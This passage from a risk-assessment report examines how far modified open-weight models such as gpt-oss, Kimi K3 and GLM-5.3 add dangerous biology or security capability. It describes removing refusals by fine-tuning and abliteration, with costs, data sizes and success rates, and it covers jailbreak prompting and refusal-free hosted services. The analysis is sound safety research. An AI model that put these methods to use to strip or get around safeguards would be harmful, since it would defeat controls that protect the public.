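There is little evidence yet on how much this matters for weapons. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests whether agents can use protein-design tools on viruses that infect humans, says that earlier risk assessments mostly examined language models and biological tools separately. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) argues that more recent tests that combine the two use the tools only for peripheral steps, so they miss how much the tools amplify a model's dangerous capabilities.

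Better tools could also make the laboratory results outdated. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems specialised for biology that make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, a weakness of the models their participants used. They warn against using their trial to estimate what models can do with additional tools.

### A changed model or a new system

A model connected to search or scientific tools is best assessed as a new system, because its earlier test results may no longer apply even though its weights are the same. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that the results of safety tests run without retrieval do not carry over to systems that use it. Of the five models they tested, Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest without documents and the least safe when a document contained the answer.

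To find out how much of the danger comes from the model, an evaluator could test the model alone, the model with its tools, and people using the same tools without the model. If the people do as well as the model with its tools, the model adds little, even if the combined system scores highly. Repeating the tests with a model trained on filtered data would help separate what the original model knows from what it can do with documents it retrieves.

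Which tools to include when judging a model release depends on who could get them. Anyone can connect a downloaded model to the web or to free scientific software, so it makes sense to include these, as OpenAI did with web browsing for gpt-oss. A private collection of specialist papers helps only the people who have it, unless its owner fine-tunes a model on the papers and publishes the weights. Everyone who downloads that model then gets some of what the papers contain. If the owner uses the papers only for retrieval, publishing the model doesn't share their contents.

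## How much each change added in the gpt-oss tests

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues measured both kinds of change on the same model. They removed its refusals, gave it a web browser and trained it in biology, publishing scores for each stage. They also trained a separate version in computer security.

### The assumed attacker and the yardsticks

The attacker in the study knows machine learning well, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The team simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best internal training methods. They note that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what most people who modify gpt-oss would achieve.

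The anti-refusal training was an extra stage of reinforcement learning. Afterward, the model refused almost no unsafe requests, and with a little adjustment it could keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the biology version, OpenAI added practice using the browser, public question sets, private material from experts, and laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. OpenAI made all these changes to a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with abilities similar to the published model's, and kept the modified versions private.

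OpenAI compared the gpt-oss results with those of o3, one of its closed models. In biology it used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and, in biology, with human experts.

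OpenAI had to decide whether a modified gpt-oss could reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

### The four biology tests

The table gives the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues reported on their main biology tests. Each gpt-oss column adds one change to the column before it. The o3 scores are for the version with browsing and without refusals. The rival models had no browsing.

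| Test | Released gpt-oss | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3 | Best open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-creation questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 |

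The threat-creation questions ask for long written answers about five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to its release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company designed the questions and marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific, which has worked on dangerous biological agents in national security. A language model marks the answers. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. Removing its refusals, without any biology training, raised the score to 62.5 per cent, so the released model already had most of the ability that the fully trained version later showed on these questions.

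Browsing then added 4.4 points, and the biology training added 4.6. Those 4.6 points may not all reflect new knowledge, because some of the training material also came from work with Gryphon Scientific, and the model may partly have learned what sort of answer scores well under the marking schemes.

Human experts scored about 20 per cent on these questions, less than a third of the refusal-free model's score. This gap is hard to interpret because OpenAI calls the human figure approximate, and a marking scheme that gives credit for each correct point may favour a model that writes long answers. The rival models, given jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals, scored between 66.6 and 76.8 per cent without a browser or any extra training for the study.

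The tacit-knowledge test is a multiple-choice exam on things that people usually learn by working in a field. To find an answer, an outsider might have to contact the people who wrote a paper. The released model scored 68 per cent, above the 63 per cent that marks the 80th percentile among experts with PhDs, so a user could get expert-level answers on this test without modifying the model. Removing refusals made almost no difference, browsing added 8.4 points, and the biology training added 0.3. Browsing probably helped because some of the knowledge was online, or else because the pages the model found helped it rule out wrong options.

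No version reached 80 per cent, the score for the experts' most common answers. According to the paper's text, the trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on this test, but according to the model card, o3 performed best. A gap of about a point means little. The team also had copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most common answer. This did not help, which suggests that many of the model's mistakes were consistent rather than occasional.

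ProtocolQA tests whether a model can repair a laboratory procedure. Each of its 108 questions describes a common published procedure with a serious error in it, and the bad result that followed. OpenAI checked that gpt-oss never refused these questions, so anti-refusal training could not raise the score by getting the model to answer more of them. After that training, the score fell by four points, or about four questions, which could be chance or slight damage from the training. Browsing and biology training then raised it to 1.7 points above the released model's score.

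The study's most direct attempt to add a missing skill was training gpt-oss to find errors in protocols, the task on which early experiments had shown it lagged furthest behind experts. Wallace and colleagues made the training examples by using o3 to put errors into existing protocols. The finished model scored 28.2 per cent, while the median among 19 scientists with PhDs was 42 per cent. The browser may have been less useful here than it would be to a real user, because OpenAI blocked some sites to stop the models looking up the answers.

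TroubleshootingBench is a similar test that OpenAI built from procedures that are not online. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, then introduced the kind of mistakes that happen in the lab. The three changes together raised gpt-oss's score by 2.7 points, or between one and two of the 52 questions. The 80th-percentile score among 12 experts was 36.4 per cent. The released model already beat every open-weight rival, by a margin the team found statistically significant. Most of what gpt-oss added to open-weight capability on this test was therefore available in the released model, without any refusals to remove.

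On both troubleshooting tests, o3 outscored the trained gpt-oss by more than the three changes combined had raised gpt-oss's score. An attacker would have been better off starting with a model like o3 than fully training gpt-oss.

### Where the biology gain came from

Wallace and colleagues say that most of the biology model's improvement came from anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. Their scores support this, but the two helped on different tests. The next table totals the changes in percentage points.

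| | Refusal removal | Browsing | Biology training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-creation questions | +62.5 | +4.4 | +4.6 | +71.5 |
| Other three tests combined | −4.3 | +12.4 | +4.0 | +12.1 |
| All four tests | +58.2 | +16.8 | +8.6 | +83.6 |

Refusal removal and browsing together account for about 90 per cent of the overall gain. But all the benefit of removing refusals came from the one test on which the model refused. On the other three tests, anti-refusal training lowered the combined score, and most of the gain came from browsing. Averaging all four tests could therefore wrongly suggest that anti-refusal training makes a model better at biology in general.

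Adding points across such different tests is crude, and the split would have been different if the team had made the changes in another order. A browser would probably have added nothing on the threat-creation questions while the model still refused them. Biology training might have added more to a model without a browser, because training and web pages can supply some of the same facts. The scores also do not separate the effect of having a browser from that of practice in using one.

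The final stage is the hardest to interpret. The biology training data included more anti-refusal examples, so part of the 4.6-point gain on the threat-creation questions could come from the model complying more fully. This is less likely on the other three tests, where the model rarely refused, but training added only 0.3, 2.6 and 1.1 points there, and some of the study's margins of error are several points wide. The results are consistent with the training having taught gpt-oss either a little biology or almost none.

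SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI on knowledge of particular pathogens, methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a system believed to be DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also tried the model by hand and on longer design tasks and, according to OpenAI, judged it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

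### The computer security version

For computer security, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, most at high-school or university level, and kept the professional-level exercises for testing. The trained model scored slightly higher on those than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 points below o3.

Removing refusals could not have helped, because the original model never refused these tests. Browsing added little. The trained model did not use the browser 74 per cent of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time. OpenAI had blocked sites that contained solutions.

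Most of the failures came from wasting time on slow commands, giving up on promising approaches too early, or guessing, and had little to do with knowledge of security. Wallace and colleagues think security training did little about these habits because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent. This may explain why some of the Qwen3 models described earlier improved much more after similar training. Modifiers can add more to a model whose developer has done less agent training, so the small gain for gpt-oss may not be typical.

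OpenAI's scoring method could also have hidden some improvement. The team ran 16 attempts at each exercise and estimated the chance that at least one of 12 would succeed. A model that solves an exercise in 20 per cent of attempts would score 93 per cent. If training tripled its success rate to 60 per cent, its score would rise by only 7 points. The measure would therefore barely reflect training that made the model more reliable at exercises it could sometimes solve, although that reliability matters a good deal to an attacker with one chance at a live system.

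The team tried other ways to improve the score. They fine-tuned the model on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3, and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. They also estimated how far sheer repetition could go, using this formula:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α allows for the model repeating its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. The smaller α is, the less each further attempt adds. The formula, fitted to the results, predicts that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-funded group could afford this many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed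 on a live system.

The hardest security tests were five simulated networks, in which a model had to carry out a whole operation. Every model, including o3, scored zero without help. The paper implies some success with hints, but the model card says that no model solved any scenario even then. Scoring zero both before and after training is weak evidence that the training added nothing, because a model could have got further into an attack without completing it. The later British and American tests of Kimi K3 counted the steps completed, so they could show partial progress.

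### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to check its method, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2025) says its review was narrow. OpenAI wanted recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It says that OpenAI asked for one substantive cut, a comparison with an earlier draft of the paper, and that METR's conclusions did not change.

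METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. In one of the six, it asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the modification, and to specify which failures were due to refusal and which to lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing scores for the version with only its refusals removed, and METR considers the request met. Readers can use those scores to estimate how much refusals affected each test, but not to tell whether a particular wrong answer was due to refusal or lack of ability.

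METR's advice also led OpenAI to correct an early version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, and to retest them all. METR also urged OpenAI to train on material more like ProtocolQA, which led to the data set of protocols with deliberate errors. ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so an improvement there could have decided whether a modified model counted as High.

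METR says OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI may have included one that METR classes as only partly addressed. According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

OpenAI declined a reviewer's recommendation to measure what someone could achieve by using a closed model wherever it would answer and an open one wherever it refused. OpenAI replied that its closed models refused only the threat-creation questions, so the other tests would reveal little about combining models this way. That is true of harmless proxy questions, but the reply leaves out the case where the combination would matter most, a real project with many harmless steps and a few that a closed model would refuse.

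OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. The paper describes the decision as holistic, also taking account of threat models and safeguards. Outsiders can therefore see that training raised gpt-oss's ProtocolQA score from 26.5 to 28.2 per cent, and that experts score much higher, but they cannot check how close OpenAI considered the model to be to High.

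### What the study could have missed

Wallace and colleagues describe their subject as "worst-case" risk, but their training could not produce the worst case. They say their data sets were small and covered the necessary skills incompletely. The security exercises, for example, included plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also ran the model in simple scaffolds, although earlier work had found that agents do better when the scaffold divides a task among several of them.

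The largest omission is that the team did not try to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's pretraining text. They acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge of the world, and that further pretraining on the removed documents might have achieved more than reinforcement learning. O'Brien and colleagues did restore missing biology by training on documents, though slowly and in far smaller models. The small gains from OpenAI's biology training are good evidence about the method it used, but they don't show how much an attacker with the missing texts could teach gpt-oss.

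The study also did not cover attackers with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias. The team did not train those models in biology or remove their refusals by training, so it understated what an attacker could get from them. If gpt-oss barely outperformed them under these conditions, its lead probably would not have been larger if the others had received the same training. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little to what was already available, but it does not show how dangerous any of the models were in absolute terms.

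Test scores also don't measure how often a model misleads its user. Wallace and colleagues say they did not account for the rate of false statements. According to the model card, gpt-oss-120b wrongly answered 78 per cent of a set of short factual questions without a browser.

### Later models

OpenAI has since relied on the study for another release, the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content according to a policy. OpenAI reasoned that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied because it had trained these models without additional biological or security data. It did test their safety in ordinary chat again. Reusing the estimate but retesting safety makes sense if fine-tuning can easily disturb refusals but is unlikely to add a specialist capability by accident. The earlier estimate also came from versions trained directly in the dangerous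 fields, which leaves some margin for anything the new models picked up.

The 2026 abliteration tests on Apertus 1.5 repeated only part of the gpt-oss tests, because they did not examine what capability a skilled group could add by further training.

The conclusion about gpt-oss does not transfer to stronger models. The version of gpt-oss trained for security failed every simulated network in 2025 unless it had help, while Kimi K3 once completed an attack on one in 2026 with no reported extra training. The networks were different, so the results are not directly comparable. But an attacker choosing a model today would have little reason to start with gpt-oss, and OpenAI's scores do not measure how much the same training would add to a newer model.

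## Money, data and expertise needed for each change

OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. But most of the improvement in its biology tests came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser, which attackers with far less money could also do.

### The falling cost of refusal removal

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained several of Meta's Llama 2 models, including one with 70 billion weights, to stop refusing requests. They had a budget of under $200 and one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

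In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and cost under 50 cents, or took half an hour on a free cloud service. Volkov estimates that removing refusals took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and attributes the fall to better algorithms.

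Comparing $200 with $2.50 somewhat exaggerates the fall in cost. The $200 is the upper limit of a budget for several models, while the $2.50 covers only the computing for one run. It excludes the cost of the training data, which in Volkov's case consisted of at least 5,000 questions with answers.

The amount of data needed has fallen too. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which describes software for measuring the capabilities that safeguards hide, includes a training set of only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Young says abliteration requires a few hundred prompts and a single GPU, and nobody has to write dangerous answers.

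By 2026, removing refusals by abliteration also took much less skill. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, says it used to be a job for a senior data scientist. He says anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it, and an automated tool can do it in as little as a few minutes.

That can only be true of small models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, far more memory than a laptop at that price has. Volkov's 2024 figures are a better guide for a model of that size.

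Refusal removal is also cheap because the developer has already paid to turn the base model into an assistant. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that harmful fine-tuning of finished chat models took 1 to 1.83 GPU-hours. Training a base model to follow instructions, without teaching it to refuse, would have taken 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours.

### The four changes compared

The table compares refusal removal with three ways of adding capability. The figures come from particular experiments, so they are only a rough guide to the money, data and expertise needed for another model or subject.

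| Change | Computing | Data | Human expertise | Time | How the modifier knows it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | Under $2.50 for a model with 70 billion weights | Tens to thousands of example requests, sometimes with answers | Little, with automated tools | Minutes to hours | The model stops refusing test requests |
| Knowledge training | Under $100 for a model with 6.9 billion weights | Tens of thousands of specialist documents | Enough to choose reliable texts and judge the answers | About a day on one GPU, plus the time to find the texts | A specialist marks the answers, or scores rise on questions that specialists wrote |
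| Skill training | About $121 in one security study, seven figures in OpenAI's scenario | Successful attempts or expert demonstrations | Skill in machine learning, plus subject experts if software cannot mark the work | About a day on one GPU in the security study, longer if people mark the work | Software confirms success, or an expert or experiment does |
| Retrieval | Little beyond the cost of running the model | A document containing the answer | Enough to find the document and judge whether it is right | Minutes | The answer agrees with a source the user trusts |

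Maiwald and colleagues estimated a cost of $100 for the 305-million-token biology run, and Normann and colleagues spent $121 on their small Linux model. The training times are based on an assumed rental price of about $4.50 per GPU per hour.

Computing costs explain little of why adding capability and removing refusals differ in difficulty, because a small training run is cheap whatever the training data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small closed model through OpenAI cost $17.42 on one general set of instructions and $37.95 on another. Someone who can afford to remove a model's refusals can usually also afford to train it on a few thousand documents.

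Good data for adding capability is harder to get, because the knowledge a released model lacks is more likely to come from specialist collections or people who have done the work than from textbooks. Although OpenAI had private material from experts when it trained gpt-oss in biology, the model improved very little on the laboratory troubleshooting tests.

It is also hard to tell whether the training has worked, whereas anyone can see whether a model still refuses. The automatic count of refusals is imprecise, though. Young found that it differed from an independent judge's count by an average of seven percentage points per model.

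A novice who trains a model in virology can't easily check the result, because a wrong answer may sound as convincing as a right one. A public benchmark helps a little, but a model can raise its score by learning patterns in the questions. Proving that a model helps people in a real laboratory requires a trial at least as large as Hong and colleagues'.

An attacker doesn't need evidence of that standard, but a group training a model in a dangerous field does need someone who can recognise a good answer. That person could probably supply some of the missing knowledge directly. Groups without such an expert gain the most from the model but are also the least able to train it well.

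Skills that a computer can check are the main exception. In the security studies described earlier, Wei and colleagues improved an agent for under $36 and Normann and colleagues trained one for about $121, both without human grading. But building training environments that check the work takes skill, and automatic checking doesn't guarantee a gain, as OpenAI's security training of gpt-oss showed.

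With retrieval, the user has to judge whether the retrieved document is reliable, which can be as hard for a novice as judging a trained model's answer.

The rule that removing refusals is cheap and adding capability is expensive holds fairly well for biology but much less well for computer security. The cost depends largely on whether whoever modifies the model can tell success from failure without an expert.

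### Refusal removal in the largest models

Most of the low prices for refusal removal are for models with at most 70 billion weights. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) abliterated 24 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 billion weights to one trillion (Moonshot's Kimi K2). They work for a security company that wants models to help with authorised attacks, so they tried to remove only the refusals about computer security.

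The whole study took about 600 GPU-hours on a server with eight GPUs. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $2,700, or a little over $100 per model. The results were much harder to predict, as some models lost their refusals on every subject while Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7 hardly changed. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that susceptibility depended on the type of safety training and the model's design, not its size.

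Selective removal cut Kimi K2's refusals of security requests from 100 to 7 per cent on the team's own test, but only from 88 to 51 per cent on prompts from public benchmarks. Someone who relies on a home-made test could therefore think the job nearly finished when the model still refuses about half of such requests. Selective removal also took more expertise than removing all refusals, because the team's first sets of prompts removed refusals of every kind. Other groups had already published versions of Kimi K2 that refused at most 20 per cent of requests in any category.

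A model that resists one attempt to remove its refusals may not resist another. The team used the same standard approach on all 24 models and did not tailor it to the resistant ones. In Young's tests, one edit made Gemma-4-31B refuse more than before, but a different method left it refusing almost nothing. Newer models were not consistently harder to modify either. With one family of methods, they kept up to 37 percentage points more refusal than their predecessors, but with another method, one newer model kept 26 points less.

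Modifying a model can also damage its abilities. Hadetskyi and colleagues found almost no damage on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, with the largest loss being 2.8 points in DeepSeek-V3. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports changes of at most 2.1 points on the same exam in six models with 8 to 32 billion weights.

Results on harder tests are less reassuring. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that, after abliteration, four models that work through problems step by step typically lost 5 to 30 per cent of their original scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning questions. A model that had scored 60 would drop to between 42 and 57. Two of the comparisons showed no loss.

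The difference may come from the models or how they were edited, but small errors that a multiple-choice exam would miss could also plausibly harm long reasoning. That would matter most for the largest models, since people choose them for difficult work. MMLU scores alone are weak evidence that a model of this size with its refusals removed is as good as the original.

Side effects seen in one modified model may not recur in another. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* compared abliterated models from two families, all made by the same publisher with the same method, and found that expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. Each new model therefore needs its own tests, which require a lot of hardware if the model is very large.

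### The cost of running a very large model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. It uses only a fraction of them for each piece of text, but the computer has to keep them all in memory, where they take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, according to Bloomberg's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors*.

Estimates of the necessary hardware vary widely:

- *Kimi K3*, a guide from the GPU-rental company Vast.ai, gives a minimum of one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips.
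- Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, suggests 12 to 16 of the older H200 chips, in a system costing 100 to 200 million yen (very roughly $1 million).
- 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, cites official advice to use at least 64 chips, which would cost about 17 million yuan (well over $2 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts.

The lower figures are probably enough to run the model at all, and the highest figure is probably enough to serve many users at a good speed. Raymond considers even the middle option unrealistic for an individual but possible for a company or research institute.

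For a model like this, the cost of removing refusals matters less than the cost of using the result. Running a private copy without refusals takes the same hardware as running the original. A user who needs the model for a few days can rent a server instead of buying one. The rental company could then identify the customer, though it may not know what the customer is running.

### Refusal-free models as a service

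Hosted services remove the hardware barrier. In September 2026, a Californian start-up called Abliteration began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 without most of its refusals, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The original model has 753 billion weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its developer, Z.ai, had delayed publishing them because of cybersecurity risk. Abliteration advertises its version for offensive security work.

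Customers use the service through a web browser or a programming interface, so they don't need a GPU or any knowledge of abliteration. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for the original model. Removing refusals doesn't make a model larger, so the stripped version should cost about the same to run, whatever the start-up charges for it. The start-up isn't the only supplier, since one reseller passes requests to several companies that host abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

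The start-up claims that the original model's reasoning and programming ability carry over unchanged. The losses found in other reasoning models are a good reason to test this claim independently.

A hosted service restores some of the control that a developer loses by publishing weights. The start-up told Gizmodo that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. But it had not introduced robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. A careful criminal might still prefer a weaker model on a private computer, where no company can see the requests.

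SC Media reports that some security firms find such services useful for practice attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. The firms that fine-tune may need more than a model that doesn't refuse requests.

### What later users pay

The first person to modify a model supplies most of the money, data and expertise the change requires. Volkov's method produced a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone could attach to their own copy of Llama 3 to remove its refusals. Somebody also published a good abliterated copy of the 70-billion-weight version 20 days after Meta released the original. WXXI News counts more than 6,000 abliterated models on the hosting site Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Most users who want a model without refusals now only need to download one of these.

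Added capability spreads in the same way once somebody publishes the weights. If OpenAI's imagined attacker spent a million dollars training a model and then released it, anyone else could use it for free. The high cost of a modification therefore protects the public only while its maker keeps the modified model private. A criminal group might well keep it private, to preserve its advantage or to sell access. A biology company with a lawful purpose has more reason to publish its model, and a hosting site's rules against models trained for harm might not apply to it.

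Later users still pay to run the model, and for a model the size of Kimi K3, that is the larger expense. They also inherit any damage or false information that the first modifier failed to notice, and may be less able to detect it.

A modification also becomes outdated when the model it was made for does. When a better model appears, somebody has to repeat the work. Removing refusals again may take a few hours. Repeating specialist training costs less than the first time if the modifier has kept the data, but someone who knows the subject still has to test the new model.

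## From a compliant answer to real help with a weapon

After someone removes a model's refusals, it is easy to see that the model answers more questions, but much harder to find out whether those answers would help anyone make a weapon. Tests can measure four different things that help answer that question.

| What the test measures | How testers measure it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
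| Whether the model answers | They count refusals | The answer may be wrong |
| Whether the answer is correct | An expert marks it, or they compare it with an answer key | The reader may be unable to carry it out |
| Whether a person can use it | They watch people attempt the task with the model's help | The same people might have managed without the model |
| Whether the person gets further than without it | They compare people who have the model with people who don't | The task may be easier than making a real weapon |

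Suppose a team asks a model 100 questions about laboratory tasks. The released version answers 10, and the version without refusals answers 95. Experts judge 60 of those 95 answers correct. Novices who follow the answers complete 20 of the tasks, while a similar group with only a search engine completes 16, so the modified model's uplift is four tasks.

Researchers sometimes use "uplift" to mean something less than real help with a weapon. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, calls the refusal rate "too coarse" and also measures whether correct answers reach the user. But it uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark scores, and distinguishes this from a change in what people can do.

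Most tests of modified models only count refusals. The general-ability tests in the abliteration studies can show that an edit did little damage, but not that the answers to harmful prompts were correct. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by grading answers for correctness, and the Apertus developers examined what their abliterated models wrote, but neither team tested whether people could use the answers. Journalists who try uncensored models can usually report only that the model complied, because they can't safely test its instructions.

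### High scores for wrong answers

A model can comply fully with a harmful request and still be useless. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) deliberately built such models as a defence. He assumed that people would succeed in removing the refusals, so he simulated abliteration during training and trained each model to respond to it with fluent answers that were wrong in some important way. He also trained each model to keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones normally when the simulated edit was absent.

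Seven of the eight models met the targets he had set in advance. After he abliterated those seven, 51 to 90 per cent of their answers to hazardous chemical and biological questions had what he calls a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. The rate was 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for the same models abliterated without the defence.

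A benchmark called FORTRESS did not detect this change. It has expert-written questions about CBRN weapons and explosives, and graders check each answer against a list of points it should contain. Scores did not change on any of the six models Russinovich tested with it. To find out why, he falsified details in 24 high-scoring answers from models without the defence, and none of them lost any credit. The graders were checking whether an answer contained the right kind of content, so a wrong quantity earned as much credit as a right one.

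Benchmarks that rate the quality of harmful answers did little better. The table shows results for four of the models after abliteration, on 50 questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. An automatic grader rates how useful each answer appears, from 0 to 1, and a separate judge looks for fatal flaws.

| Model | Apparent quality, without and with the defence | Answers with a fatal flaw, without and with the defence |
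|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 → 0.74 | 32% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.78 → 0.89 | 16% → 57% |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.98 → 0.80 | 3% → 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.89 → 0.72 | 55% → 78% |

With the defence, Qwen3.5-27B's answers looked more useful to an attacker, although more than half of them would now fail. Its scores on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge also did not drop meaningfully, because the defence changes what the model writes without removing the underlying knowledge. To detect the difference, a tester has to check the model's written answers for correctness.

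With only its refusals removed, gpt-oss-20b gave fatally flawed answers to 45 per cent of the hazardous questions in Russinovich's main test. The figure for gemma-4-31B, modified the same way, was 2 per cent. Counting only refusals would have made the two models look about equally dangerous.

These figures depend heavily on an automatic judge, GPT-4.1. A CBRN expert who rechecked 154 of its verdicts confirmed 86 per cent of the fatal flaws it had identified, but also found flaws in many answers it had passed. Adjusting for this cuts the estimated effect of the defence roughly in half. The defence is also much less effective against an attacker with another source of correct information. A failed answer can still be dangerous, since 6.9 per cent of the defended models' outputs were potentially more hazardous than a correct answer would have been. Russinovich has not released any of the models.

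Compliance scores count an answer the same whether it is exactly right or dangerously wrong. The defence exposes this weakness even if it is not reliable.

### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the 153 novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The team told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each novice was in.

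Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an RNA sample. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Of the people with models, 5.2 per cent did so, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet.

After seeing how few people finished, the team combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models would make a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. If 20 per cent of novices would succeed without a language model, about 28 per cent would succeed with one. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access might have lowered a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. This analysis is weaker evidence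 than one planned in advance.

The trial also had less statistical power than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Experts and skilled forecasters in a separate survey predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the rates the team observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence only against a very large effect from these models.

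Some results suggested that the models helped. People with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 per cent of people with models succeeded at this task, compared with 63 per cent of those without. The team compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so the result for this one task could be due to chance.

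Participants in the trial used leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Switching off the classifiers does not remove the refusals trained into the models themselves, so the trial did not test refusal-free models. This affects what can be concluded from it about modified models.

However, refusals probably had little effect on the result, because the cells, bacteria and virus were all harmless and the tasks resemble ordinary laboratory work. Removing refusals also would not have corrected the wrong DNA sequences and reagents that the models suggested. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a mid-2025 model without refusals could help a novice with this kind of work. Models would have been more likely to refuse a request that named a dangerous virus, and a model with its refusals removed might have had an advantage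 there that the trial did not measure.

The trial's participants could use o3, which roughly matched or beat the modified gpt-oss on OpenAI's biology tests, so a novice using gpt-oss with its refusals removed would probably have done no better than they did. The trial is much weaker evidence about Kimi K3 and other models released a year later.

### Attack plans on paper

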